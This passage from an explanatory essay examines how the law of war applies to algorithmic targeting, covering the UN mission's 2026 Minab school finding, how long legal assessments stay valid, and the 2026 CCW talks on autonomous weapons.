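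Some of the errors are avoidable. Suppose an analyst checks every alert with a second sensor, and this removes 95 percent of the false alarms and 10 percent of the real trucks. Eight real trucks and one civilian vehicle would remain, so about 89 percent of the attacks would be on real targets. These figures hold only if the analyst's mistakes are independent of the drone's. The Protocol doesn't specify whether 89 percent is enough. The analyst would still have to check each truck for anything in the picture that raises doubt, and the presumption of civilian use would apply to a van outside a bakery.

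Even after verifying the trucks, the staff would still have to assess proportionality. A warhead that was acceptable on an empty desert track may kill the passengers of the next three cars in a traffic jam. The staff would have to estimate this risk for each street and time of day. Someone would also need a working video link and a way to call off the strike. If jamming cut the link, the drone would have to abandon its attack, whereas over the desert the commander might have let it continue.

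The commander could instead restrict the drone to a walled army depot inside the city at night. If nine in ten vehicles there are military and the vehicles look as they did in the desert, more than 99 percent of attacks would be on real targets. A test over a similar depot would be much easier to arrange than one of the whole city.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

The Minab school strike made the legal consequences of a wrong target a practical question. In conclusions published on September 17, 2026, the UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects.

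The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that US forces had intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, but the mission found that they did not verify it adequately. The mission considered their failure to update the intelligence and check whether the building was military worse than negligence. Its report states that US forces attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and were reckless about that possibility. The mission found no evidence that the school was used for military purposes.

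The accounts that blame an outdated database entry do not mention the suspected presence of a commander. Both explanations could be true if the old entry made the new intelligence seem plausible. But the Protocol gives a school as an example of an object that attackers must presume to be civilian, so a single doubtful report would be a poor basis for overcoming that presumption.

According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It thus called a precise attack indiscriminate because of how the attackers had chosen the target. If courts accepted this, the law on indiscriminate attacks would cover classification errors as well as dispersion, and the Zagreb judgment would matter much more for algorithms. A defence lawyer could object that an attack on one chosen building is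 the opposite of indiscriminate, and that the fault was a failure to verify.

The mission's other finding against the United States is closer to the Zagreb case. The mission concluded that a missile attack in Lamerd on the same day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, was also indiscriminate. US Central Command denies carrying out that strike.

Human rights groups had earlier distinguished carelessness from recklessness. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In remarks published by Common Dreams, Erika Guevara-Rosas of Amnesty International said that failing to recognise the school would indicate gross negligence, and that the attack would be reckless if US forces knew the school was there and still did not take feasible precautions.

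The distinction matters for anyone warned about an algorithm. An official who has read that a recogniser fails in towns, and approves it for a town anyway, knows of a risk that an uninformed official does not. This could give officials a reason to avoid tests that might reveal failures. The duty to do everything feasible weakens that reason, because skipping a practical check can itself break the rules.

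The White House replied that the Human Rights Council had accomplished nothing for human rights and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department gave the findings no credibility, noting that the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither response, as Gulf News reports them, addressed the evidence about verification. President Trump said in June that nobody hit the school on purpose. Even if he is right, that does not refute the mission's finding, which rests on recklessness rather than purpose.

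*U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no answer. The mission therefore had to infer what American officials knew, which is the hardest part of recklessness to establish. Its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is much lower than a criminal court's, and its report does not bind the United States. Neither Iran nor the United States has ratified the Protocol, so any case would have to rest on customary law.

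### How long an assessment stays valid

A legal assessment made before an attack may be out of date within hours. Sari cites three questions that researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute raised in 2021: how far ahead of an attack someone may make the assessment, how long it stays valid after an autonomous weapon starts operating, and whether anyone must keep it current. States have not settled any of them.

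A fixed limit in hours on a commander's assessment is easy to enforce but may not match when conditions change. Suppose a district under curfew contains 40 military trucks and 10 civilian vehicles, and a drone detects 90 percent of military trucks but wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles. Nearly all of its alerts are correct. When the curfew ends, 2,000 civilian vehicles enter, the drone raises about 40 false alarms, and fewer than half of its alerts are correct. The commander's assessment therefore stops being valid when the curfew ends, regardless of how many hours have passed.

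It would make sense for every authorisation to list events that suspend the weapon's use until someone repeats the assessment. These could include the end of a curfew, a new version of the software, the first sign of new camouflage or a confirmed strike on the wrong object. The enemy could then stop the weapons by sending in a few decoys, and commanders might complain about this, but an attack that rests on an expired assessment has no better legal basis than one with no assessment.

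Shoker and Dorsey want systems assessed from design to use, with independent auditors who can examine both the software and how people work with it. They would also reverse the burden of proof, so that the public could require states to prove before using a system that it can operate within the law, instead of asking for evidence of harm afterward. Kuntz similarly demands predictions of accuracy before use.

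They also argue that if technology makes an additional precaution feasible, the law may require more of those who have it. This applies especially to rich armed forces. Once a command has software that can compare a target list with public maps in minutes, it will struggle to explain why it struck a school that the maps showed. An army without such software would face a lower standard. The higher standard follows fairly directly from the word "feasible", and the software makes the extra check easy, though some commanders may see the standard as a penalty for buying better tools.

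### What states agreed in 2026

A December 2025 draft by negotiators under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons, would have prohibited using a lethal autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. The draft also called for limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. Testing would include realistic simulations of use in operational environments. Machine learning during a mission could not significantly change the mission's parameters without human intervention.

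A July 2026 draft was more explicit about accuracy. It would require such weapons to identify and select targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way, and would require states to test them in "realistic and variable" environments. The ICRC welcomed both requirements in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The ICRC has long wanted autonomous weapons to be limited to attacking objects that are military by nature, and it regretted that the July draft no longer contained this limit. Its example was a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian service before the strike. The draft also had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

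Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text, adopted in early September, also dropped the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the text is non-binding and that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment.

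Part of the idea remained in looser wording. The group's chair presented the result at a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". This is weaker than requiring reliability, because staff can understand quite well that a weapon will be wrong a third of the time.

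According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, said before the text was adopted that each state would conduct legal reviews under its own obligations. It also denied that the text creates new duties. States that share a commitment to review weapons may therefore review them very differently.

The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on November 21. States there gave a group of experts two years to work out an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Most states wanted a binding agreement, but the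 United States and Russia opposed one, and the convention works by consensus.

The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, pointing to a UN General Assembly committee resolution in October in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Even if the new group restores the deleted requirement of reliability, its rules would apply only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, and not to a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day for people to approve.
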